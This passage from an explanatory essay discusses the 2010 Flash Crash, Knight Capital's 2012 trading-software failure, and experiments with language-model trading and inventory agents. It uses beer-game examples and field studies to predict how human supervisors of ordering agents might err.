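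Sarao's guilt doesn't establish what caused the crash, because he knew his own intentions but not what the market would have done without him. The timing also weakens the case that he caused it, since his layered orders came off the book at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) looked at all the orders on the book, including those that never led to a trade. They found that large piles of orders far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. They considered it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and found that the data fit the regulators' original account of a nervous market and a badly executed sale. But they can't rule out that some programs reacted to the imbalance and so drove other traders away, because outsiders don't know how the programs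 worked.

Others emphasise the connections between markets. Arbitrageurs buy something where it is cheap and sell it, or an equivalent, where it is expensive, so a seller in one market can reach buyers in another. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, presents suggestive evidence that these connections broke down. An INSEAD Knowledge article about their work adds that the first stocks to show such a breakdown were also the first to crash.

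I don't think blaming one actor rules out blaming the structure of the market, but the choice between these explanations affects what a regulator would fix.

Without the mutual fund's sale, there might have been no crash that afternoon, but the next large sale could have caused one. Aldrich and colleagues point out that if a trader as small as Sarao could have had such an effect, markets would be alarmingly fragile. In that case, banning him from trading would remove one danger but not the fragility. The Nautilus article *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, where the parts interact in complex ways and problems spread quickly.

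After a beer game, the leader can turn over the customer cards and show the players that demand rose only once. Nobody can rerun the trading of 6 May without Sarao or without the mutual fund's program, so the dispute over their roles may never be settled.

### Do trading halts help?

At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. It does this when a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6% at that day's prices. Stop orders are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can lower the price enough to set off the next.

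During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new starting price. On 6 May, the price steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 2:55 it had returned to its level before the crash.

The pause lasted five seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to read a warning but is long for programs that trade many times a second. The regulators concluded that it eased some of the selling pressure and gave buyers time to return.

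Labels marking trade reports as late may also have helped prices recover. Aldrich and colleagues found that, as the crash began, reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the same index, started arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to carry these labels, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards, shortly after the halt. Traders may have withdrawn because the prices they saw made no sense, and returned when they understood why. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and leave open the possibility that the recovery needed the halt as well. The regulators didn't think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

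We can't estimate from one halt how much halts help on average. A better test would compare many cases in which the price moved just far enough to trigger a halt with cases in which it moved slightly less.

Pauses can also do damage, as they did that same afternoon. When prices plunged, many firms' trading systems stopped automatically, as designed, so that staff could check whether the data were right and how much risk the firm was taking. Some firms then returned with smaller offers, and a significant number left the market altogether.

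Each of these pauses protected the firm that made it. But with so many firms paused, some shares had no serious buyers or sellers left. The only offers were placeholders at absurd prices, which firms had posted because the rules required them to quote a price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. The exchanges and an industry regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash.

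A halt by the exchange stops every trader at once and lets orders build up for the auction, but when a single firm pauses, everyone else keeps trading with one fewer buyer.

None of the existing market-wide halts triggered that day. The SEC and the exchanges soon began a trial that paused trading in any of the larger listed shares for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Unlike a five-second pause, this gives people some time to look at what is happening.

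### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost control of a trading program. The failure involved a single faulty program, so it provides little evidence about how programs amplify one another. It is more useful as a record of how people responded while an automated system was going wrong. The details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

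The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had just installed new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician had missed the eighth, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old code. When orders reached the eighth server with that switch on, the old code started running again.

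The old code had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved this counter in 2005 without retesting the old code, so the eighth server kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the program.

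A beer game player who forgets what she has on order still counts the beer once it arrives, but Knight's server didn't count even its completed trades. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with roughly $6.65 billion in positions it didn't want and lost more than $460 million on them.

Staff had a chance to catch the fault before trading began. From about 8:01 a.m., Knight's system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the program and an error involving the old code. But Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

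When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to the program, so exceeding it didn't stop any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

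Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an emergency. Its technology team tried to find and fix the fault while the program stayed connected to the market and kept sending orders, so each minute of investigation added to the damage. A player in the beer game can spend half an hour investigating a strange order and lose nothing, because play doesn't continue until she acts.

Nobody needed to understand the fault to stop the program. The SEC criticised Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it, and no procedure for halting the program when it behaved abnormally. A simple count would have shown 212 customer orders going in and far too many orders coming out.

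The SEC also found that some of Knight's position limits left out orders the firm had sent but not yet completed. This is like limiting a beer-game player's stock without counting her supply line. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first the agency had brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

### Traders built on language models

The programs in the Flash Crash followed rules that people had written. A language model can trade without such rules, which makes it harder to predict how a group of language models will react to one another.

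Economists often study bubbles in small experimental markets where they know what the asset is worth. Suppose an asset pays $1 a round for ten rounds and is worthless after that. It is worth $10 at the start and $5 halfway through. If traders pay $15 for it halfway through, they have created a bubble, and anyone still holding the asset near the end will lose money.

Human traders have often produced bubbles and crashes in experimental markets. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models don't behave like people in these markets, so the record of human bubbles is a poor guide to what the models will do. *Machine Spirits* (2026) also studies how language-model agents speculate and adapt in asset markets.

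*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) compares markets in which every trading agent uses the same model with markets that mix several models. In each of 20 rounds, the agents receive the state of the market and its history and submit orders. A clearing mechanism combines the orders to set a price.

The comparison matters because identical traders may all want to do the same thing at once. Suppose each of ten traders has an even chance of wanting to sell. If they decide independently, all ten will want to sell about once in 1,000 rounds. If they are copies of one model and always reach the same decision, all ten will want to sell in half of all rounds, and none will find a buyer in the group.

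In the beer game, four copies of a better model worked well together. A market could be different, because a trade needs one trader who wants to sell and another who wants to buy.

Markets that trade in rounds are also a poor test of sudden crashes. Every agent gets to respond before the price changes, whereas on 6 May some traders withdrew because prices were moving too fast for them to tell what was going on.

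### How far does the comparison with the beer game go?

In both settings, an agent can react to the effects of its own earlier actions without recognising them as its own. Bordeebook's program treated profnath's price as outside information, although profnath had based it on bordeebook's own price. The mutual fund's program did the same with trading volume, which included its own sales and the trades those sales had triggered.

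A market has no fixed chain, though. A high-frequency trader may buy from a firm and sell to it a second later, so neither is upstream of the other and researchers can't calculate a bullwhip ratio. They could still run a simulated market many times and measure how much the results differ, which is the part of the agent bullwhip that doesn't depend on a chain.

The delays also differ greatly, because an E-mini trade goes through almost immediately. The closest equivalent to a supply line in the Flash Crash is the contracts the program had sold that hadn't yet reached anyone who wanted to keep them. Between 2:32 and 2:45, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought, and intermediaries and arbitrageurs held the difference.

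A program that took these contracts into account would have slowed down. Many beer-game players can look up the equivalent number, but the mutual fund couldn't have, because the exchange doesn't publish who is behind each trade.

Orders waiting on an exchange are an even weaker match for beer on order, because a trader can cancel them at any moment, while beer that a player has ordered will eventually arrive. A careful count of all the sell orders on 6 May would have included Sarao's, which he never meant to be filled.

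The high-frequency traders kept their holdings within tight limits, so they don't seem to have lost track of their stock. They were more like the wholesaler in Edali and Yasarcan's simulations who corrected every gap in full and raised costs for the whole team. The crash is therefore evidence that coupled programs can amplify a disturbance, but not that they made the beer-game players' mistake.

Markets also have a correction, in that a falling share price normally attracts buyers. The beer game lacks this because the price of beer stays the same however much is in storage. The correction failed for a few minutes on 6 May, and once it returned, the E-mini recovered in about ten minutes. It never operated on the book about flies, because neither seller's pricing rule depended on whether people were buying.

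## What does the research predict for people who supervise such agents?

There seems to be no published experiment in which people set the targets for a whole chain of ordering agents while researchers record how well they do it. Any prediction about supervisors therefore has to start from something nearby, such as the mistakes of players, the behaviour of the agents, or the habits of people who oversee a single automated ordering system. Four predictions follow fairly naturally:

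1. Supervisors will repeat a correction before the first one has taken effect.
2. They will blame demand, or one of the agents, before they blame their own settings.
3. If they check each agent separately, they will miss instability that arises between the agents.
4. Good average results will hide rare, costly runs from them.

The best evidence on the human side comes from shops and warehouses where software recommends orders or targets and employees can overrule it.

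### Raising the targets twice

A player who ignores her supply line, the orders she has placed but not yet received, orders the same missing cases several times. A supervisor could make the same mistake with targets by adjusting them again for the same shortfall before her earlier changes have taken effect, even if all her agents account for their supply lines perfectly.

Suppose four agents follow order-up-to rules, customers buy 8 cases a week, and every stage has 12 cases in stock. In a week when an agent's target changes, its rule works out as

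order = latest incoming order + new target − old target.

In week 1, the supervisor decides that 12 cases is too small a reserve and raises every target by 10. The retailer orders 18 cases that week and then goes back to 8. The wholesaler orders 10 extra cases for its own new target, and another 10 in week 3, when the retailer's order for 18 arrives. The distributor orders those 20 extra cases plus 10 for its own target, and the factory brews those 30 plus 10 for its own, for a total of 40 extra cases, 10 each in weeks 1, 3, 5 and 7.

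There is nothing wrong with that total, because four reserves that are each 10 cases larger need 40 more cases. But this is the stock at the end of each week:

| Week | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 28 |
| 5 | 22 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 38 |
| 6 | 22 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 48 |
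| 8 | 22 | 22 | 12 | 12 | 68 |
| 10 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 88 |

Two weeks after the supervisor asks for more stock, the chain's storerooms hold 30 fewer cases, because those cases are on their way to the three agents that ordered them. Stock doesn't return to its starting level until week 6.

A supervisor who looks only at stock could easily conclude that 10 cases wasn't enough. If she repeats the increase in weeks 3 and 4, she will have raised every target three times before the first extra delivery reaches the retailer in week 5. The factory ends up brewing 120 extra cases instead of the 40 she wanted. The other 80 cost $40 a week to store, and customers take ten weeks to buy that many.

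Her screen could also show the sum of each agent's stock and supply line. By that measure, every agent reaches its new target in week 1, so she would have no reason to act again. But many players ignored a supply line they could see, so displaying the number may not be enough.

For supervisors, this prediction is still an inference. A good place to test it would be the electronics company described in *The effects of integrating management judgement into OUT levels* (Syntetos, Kholidasari and Naim, 2016). The company's software set an order-up-to target for each spare part, which managers could change every month. Deliveries took nine weeks, so a manager could change a target twice more before seeing the result of the first change. In roughly two years, four people made 4,419 changes to the targets of about 1,800 parts. The researchers examined the size and direction of the changes and the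 reasons for them, but not whether managers had repeated a change too soon.

Some store managers seem to act when they should wait. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that managers often delayed orders that the software recommended, rushed to order when it recommended none, and increased the amounts it recommended. Rushing to order fits the prediction if enough stock was already on its way, though the managers may have just distrusted the forecast.

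They also followed the software least when it was most accurate. The researchers think managers accept help when demand is hard to predict and rely on themselves when the task looks easy. If supervisors of agents do the same, they will interfere most in calm periods, when the agents need the least help.

Seeing good orders doesn't necessarily teach people to allow for delays, either. In a laboratory experiment described in *Report on ‘Bringing Algorithms to Practice’* (van Jaarsveld, Spiliotopoulou and Tan, 2024), 150 people each played three ten-round games as the planner for a firm that sells phones and game computers. In some games, they could press a button to apply a plan from an AI trained on the game. They applied it unchanged in about half the rounds, and the more they changed it, the lower their scores were.

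One group of 39 had the AI's plans only in the second game, while a group of 34 never had them. To test whether the first group had learned to allow for the delay in getting electronic components, the researchers compared how much of their budgets the two groups spent on these components in the early rounds of the third game, when neither group had the AI. The shares were similar. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a small benefit, and its participants made plans with an adviser's help rather than supervising agents.

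### Blaming customers for an empty shelf

After a beer game, most players draw customer demand as waves that never happened. A supervisor with excess stock might likewise suspect the customers, or an agent that seems to be misbehaving, before she checks which targets she changed last month.

Nobody seems to have asked supervisors of several agents whom they blame, but supermarket employees who oversee automatic ordering make a closely related mistake. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* covers 20,787 daily decisions about packaged meat and ready meals in three shops. Software proposed the orders, and one employee for each product group accepted or changed them. Employees cut 15% of the proposals for products that had stayed in stock over the past week, and 21% of the proposals for products that had run out. (After the researchers allowed for other influences, such as the size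 of the proposal, a recent stockout raised the chance of a cut by 1.9 percentage points.)

The researchers think employees order less of a product that has just sold out because they mistake sales for demand. Suppose customers want 10 ready meals a day but the shop has only 6. The software allows for the lost sales and proposes an order of 10, but the employee sees that the shop sold 6 and orders 6. The shop then sells 6 again, so his order appears to have been correct.

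This is a *misperception of feedback*, a failure to see that one's earlier actions have shaped one's current situation. The employee treats the sales figure as information about customers, but his own order limited how much could be sold.

In the researchers' statistical model, a cut to the software's proposal has a 37% chance of leading to a stockout if the product recently ran out, and a 15% chance otherwise. Roughly 70% of that gap, going by the model's coefficients, exists because products that had just run out were more likely to run out again even when employees accepted the proposal.

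The employees also made the opposite mistake from beer-game players, who order too much in a shortage. This is probably because unfilled orders in the beer game stay on the board as a backlog, while a supermarket has no record of customers who leave without buying. A supervisor might therefore raise targets too often if her screen shows backlogs, and lower them at the wrong time if it shows only sales.

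The managers at the electronics company also had demand on their minds. They often gave no reason for changing a target, but when they did, it was usually that demand was rising or falling. This was the stated reason in 57% of explained changes for the more important parts and 67% for the others. Syntetos and colleagues compared the managers' view with the previous 24 weeks of demand and found that they had the direction wrong in 21% of cases for the first group of parts and 24% for the second. (These percentages seem to cover all 4,419 changes, including those with no stated reason, and it isn't clear how the researchers classified the latter.)

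A manager can cite demand without blaming it, since a target is supposed to follow demand. The managers may also have had better reasons but written down the most convenient one.

In a simulation of 407 of the parts, the managers' changes made little difference. They cut the value of the stock by 1–3% for the more important parts, though service was slightly worse in one version of the simulation. They raised the value of the stock by 1% or less for the other parts. The company got the best balance of stock and service on parts where managers had explained more than three quarters of their changes. Having to give a reason may discourage pointless changes, but managers may also be more likely to write down a reason when they have a good one.

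Researchers have therefore tested only part of this prediction. People do mistake the effects of their own orders for customer behaviour, at least when the screen doesn't show lost sales. We don't know whether someone supervising several agents would suspect her own settings last.

### Looking for one faulty agent

Agents that perform well when judged separately can still raise costs for the whole supply chain. When Jiang and colleagues upgraded the wholesaler, its own costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. The agents that Long and colleagues trained separately also raised their chain's costs.

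The same agent can also help one chain and harm another. Paine (2022), in *Model-Based and Model-Free Cost Reduction in a Simulated Multi-Echelon Supply Chain*, used ordering rules fitted to the players in Sterman's experiment. He replaced the wholesaler with an agent tuned in advance and ran each team for 52 simulated weeks:

| | Original team | Agent tuned in advance | Agent that keeps studying its teammates |
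|---|---|---|---|
| Team 0 | $5,184 | $1,483 | $996 |
| Team 3 | $928 | $2,473 | $872 |

The agent tuned in advance cut one team's costs by 71% and raised the other's by 167%. Paine's tuned agents typically counted all or nearly all of their supply lines, so someone checking them for forgotten orders would probably have found nothing wrong. The agent in the last column repeatedly estimated how the other stages were ordering and adjusted its own rule, and it lowered costs in both teams.

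A sensible limit on each agent can still allow large swings in orders across the supply chain. Suppose a company approves any agent whose orders swing at most 1.5 times as widely as the orders it receives. Four agents in a chain that only just pass can turn a swing of 4 cases in customer demand into a swing of about 20 cases at the factory, because 1.5 to the fourth power is about 5.

#### Can anyone find the agent responsible?

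A supervisor who notices the swings may look for the agent that caused them. Computer scientists use the term *failure attribution* for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and the step where things went wrong. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems made up of several language models, cites about ten papers on the subject, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

Attributing failures is hard when records are incomplete. Earlier tests showed only what each agent had produced, but *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also supplied what each agent had received. Complete records made attribution up to 76% more accurate. If that is a relative gain, it would raise a method's accuracy from 25% to 44%, which is a big improvement but still leaves most failures unexplained.

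In a supply chain, a wholesaler that orders 40 cases might look reckless if the record includes only outputs. A complete record might show that the wholesaler had just received an order for 36.

Sometimes there is no single right answer about which agent to blame for a failure. When two programs drove up the price of a book about flies, for example, one investigator could reasonably blame profnath and another bordeebook. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collected attributions from several experts, along with their reasons, so that an attribution method isn't marked wrong just for disagreeing with one of them.

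The cause is even harder to find in the target-change example, because all four agents do what they should. The supervisor's second and third increases caused the 80 surplus cases. Someone who looks only at the agents can't find that cause and may well blame the factory, which placed the largest orders.

These attribution studies mostly concern agents that work together on a task and fail at it. They don't test people watching a chain with long delays, where the cause may come many weeks before the damage. Losses can also grow during the search for the cause, as they did at Knight Capital, where the program kept trading while staff looked for the fault.

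This prediction has also been only partly tested. Simulations have shown that agents can do well by their own measures while the supply chain as a whole performs worse, but researchers haven't tested whether supervisors would notice.

### An average that looks fine

Long and colleagues have tested half of the last prediction in simulation. The worst of their 30 runs with GPT-5 mini cost more than twice the average.

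If a company had 30 regional supply chains with results matching these runs, their average cost would be $3,927, or $3,764 without the worst region. That region's very high cost would raise the average at the top of the monthly report by only about 4%, which a supervisor could easily attribute to a slightly busier month.

Testing the system in advance helps only if the company runs enough tests. Suppose one run in 30 goes badly wrong. A company that tests the system ten times has a 71% chance of seeing no bad run. With 30 tests, the chance is still 36%. The company would need 89 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run. For the same reason, the worst result in 30 runs may not be the worst the system can do.

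A trial can also be too short. If the 20-week and 25-week runs with Llama 4 Maverick are comparable, the last five weeks cost almost as much as the first twenty. A supervisor who approved the system after 20 weeks would have stopped watching just as costs rose. Long and colleagues also point out that making more decisions did not by itself make their agents more reliable.

Nobody has tested whether supervisors would be fooled. A careful supervisor would ask for the worst result as well as the average, and she would be more likely to see a bad run with the 30 regions in the example than with a single chain.

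### Why a supervisor might do better than a player

A player has to place an order every week, but a supervisor can leave the agents alone. If the agents use a sound rule that counts the supply line, a single change of target passes through the chain and orders settle without further help, so the supervisor's best response to the falling stock in week 3 is to do nothing.

That may be harder than it sounds. In the constant-demand experiment, most people with programmed partners changed their orders before anything had gone wrong.

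A supervisor may also see the whole chain and have more time to think. Seeing everyone's stock helped Croson and Donohue's players, though they still neglected the supply line. Time alone seems to help less, since the people in Sterman's one-player experiment could take as long as they liked and still ordered far too much. But they had to work out every order themselves, which a supervisor of competent agents doesn't have to do.

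The closest thing to a direct test is the classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, in which 69 people managed a single stock. The score is profit as a share of what a seller would earn by meeting all demand with nothing left over:

| How orders were placed | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Person decides, with the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Language model decides, with the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
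| Language model decides, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person decides, with advice from both | 0.534 |

People did best when they had both kinds of advice and the final say. When they could only guide the model, they did no better than the model alone, and perhaps slightly worse. So people had something to contribute when they placed orders, but they contributed little as supervisors. The researchers caution that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance might change this. They kept the text of everyone's guidance, which could also be used to check whether people repeated an instruction before the first one had taken effect.

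People helped partly by noticing orders that would never arrive. In one of the three games, some shipments were lost, but the algorithm kept counting them as in transit and so recommended ordering too little. The model didn't always detect this, and people often ordered more than it recommended. This complicates the beer game's usual lesson, which is to count the whole supply line, because an agent that does so can order too little when shipments are lost. People also used their knowledge of the seasons, for example by ordering fewer blazers in summer.

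Field studies are just as mixed. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overrode the software, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* analysed 19,417 combinations of item and store at a supermarket chain. The software there did not account for the work of unpacking and shelving deliveries, and managers improved on it by moving orders from busy days to quiet ones.

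People seem to help most when they know something the software doesn't, such as that a shipment is lost or that the staff are overworked. None of these studies suggests that people track delays better than software does, a skill a supervisor would need to avoid raising the targets twice.

#### Limits on the supervisor

A company can put a guardrail on the person as well as on the agents. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* tested this idea on records from two more shops, where employees had made 842 cuts to the software's proposals and 154 of them had led to stockouts. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the software had blocked some of the cuts:

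| Cuts blocked | Share of all cuts | Reduction in stockouts after cuts | Profit | Cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 65% | 72% | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 35% | 28% | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Made after a recent stockout | 15% | 33% | +1.05% | +1.02% |

Profit on these products was about four times the cost of holding them, so the last rule is clearly the best. It blocks few decisions and lets employees use what they know in the rest. But this comparison is calculated from past records, and employees blocked from making one cut might have made another elsewhere.

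It also matters whether a limit applies to increases or decreases. Syntetos and colleagues describe a firm that recommends cash orders to bank branches, which can lower them freely but need approval to raise them. This rule would restrain someone who panics in a shortage, but it wouldn't have prevented the supermarket employees' mistake, which was ordering too little.

For a supervisor of ordering agents, the obvious equivalent is a waiting period. After she raises the targets, the software could block another increase until the extra beer arrives, which in the example above is week 5 at the retailer and week 10 at the factory. That would have prevented the 80 surplus cases. No one seems to have tested such a rule, and it would need an exception for emergencies, because customers might really start buying more in week 3.
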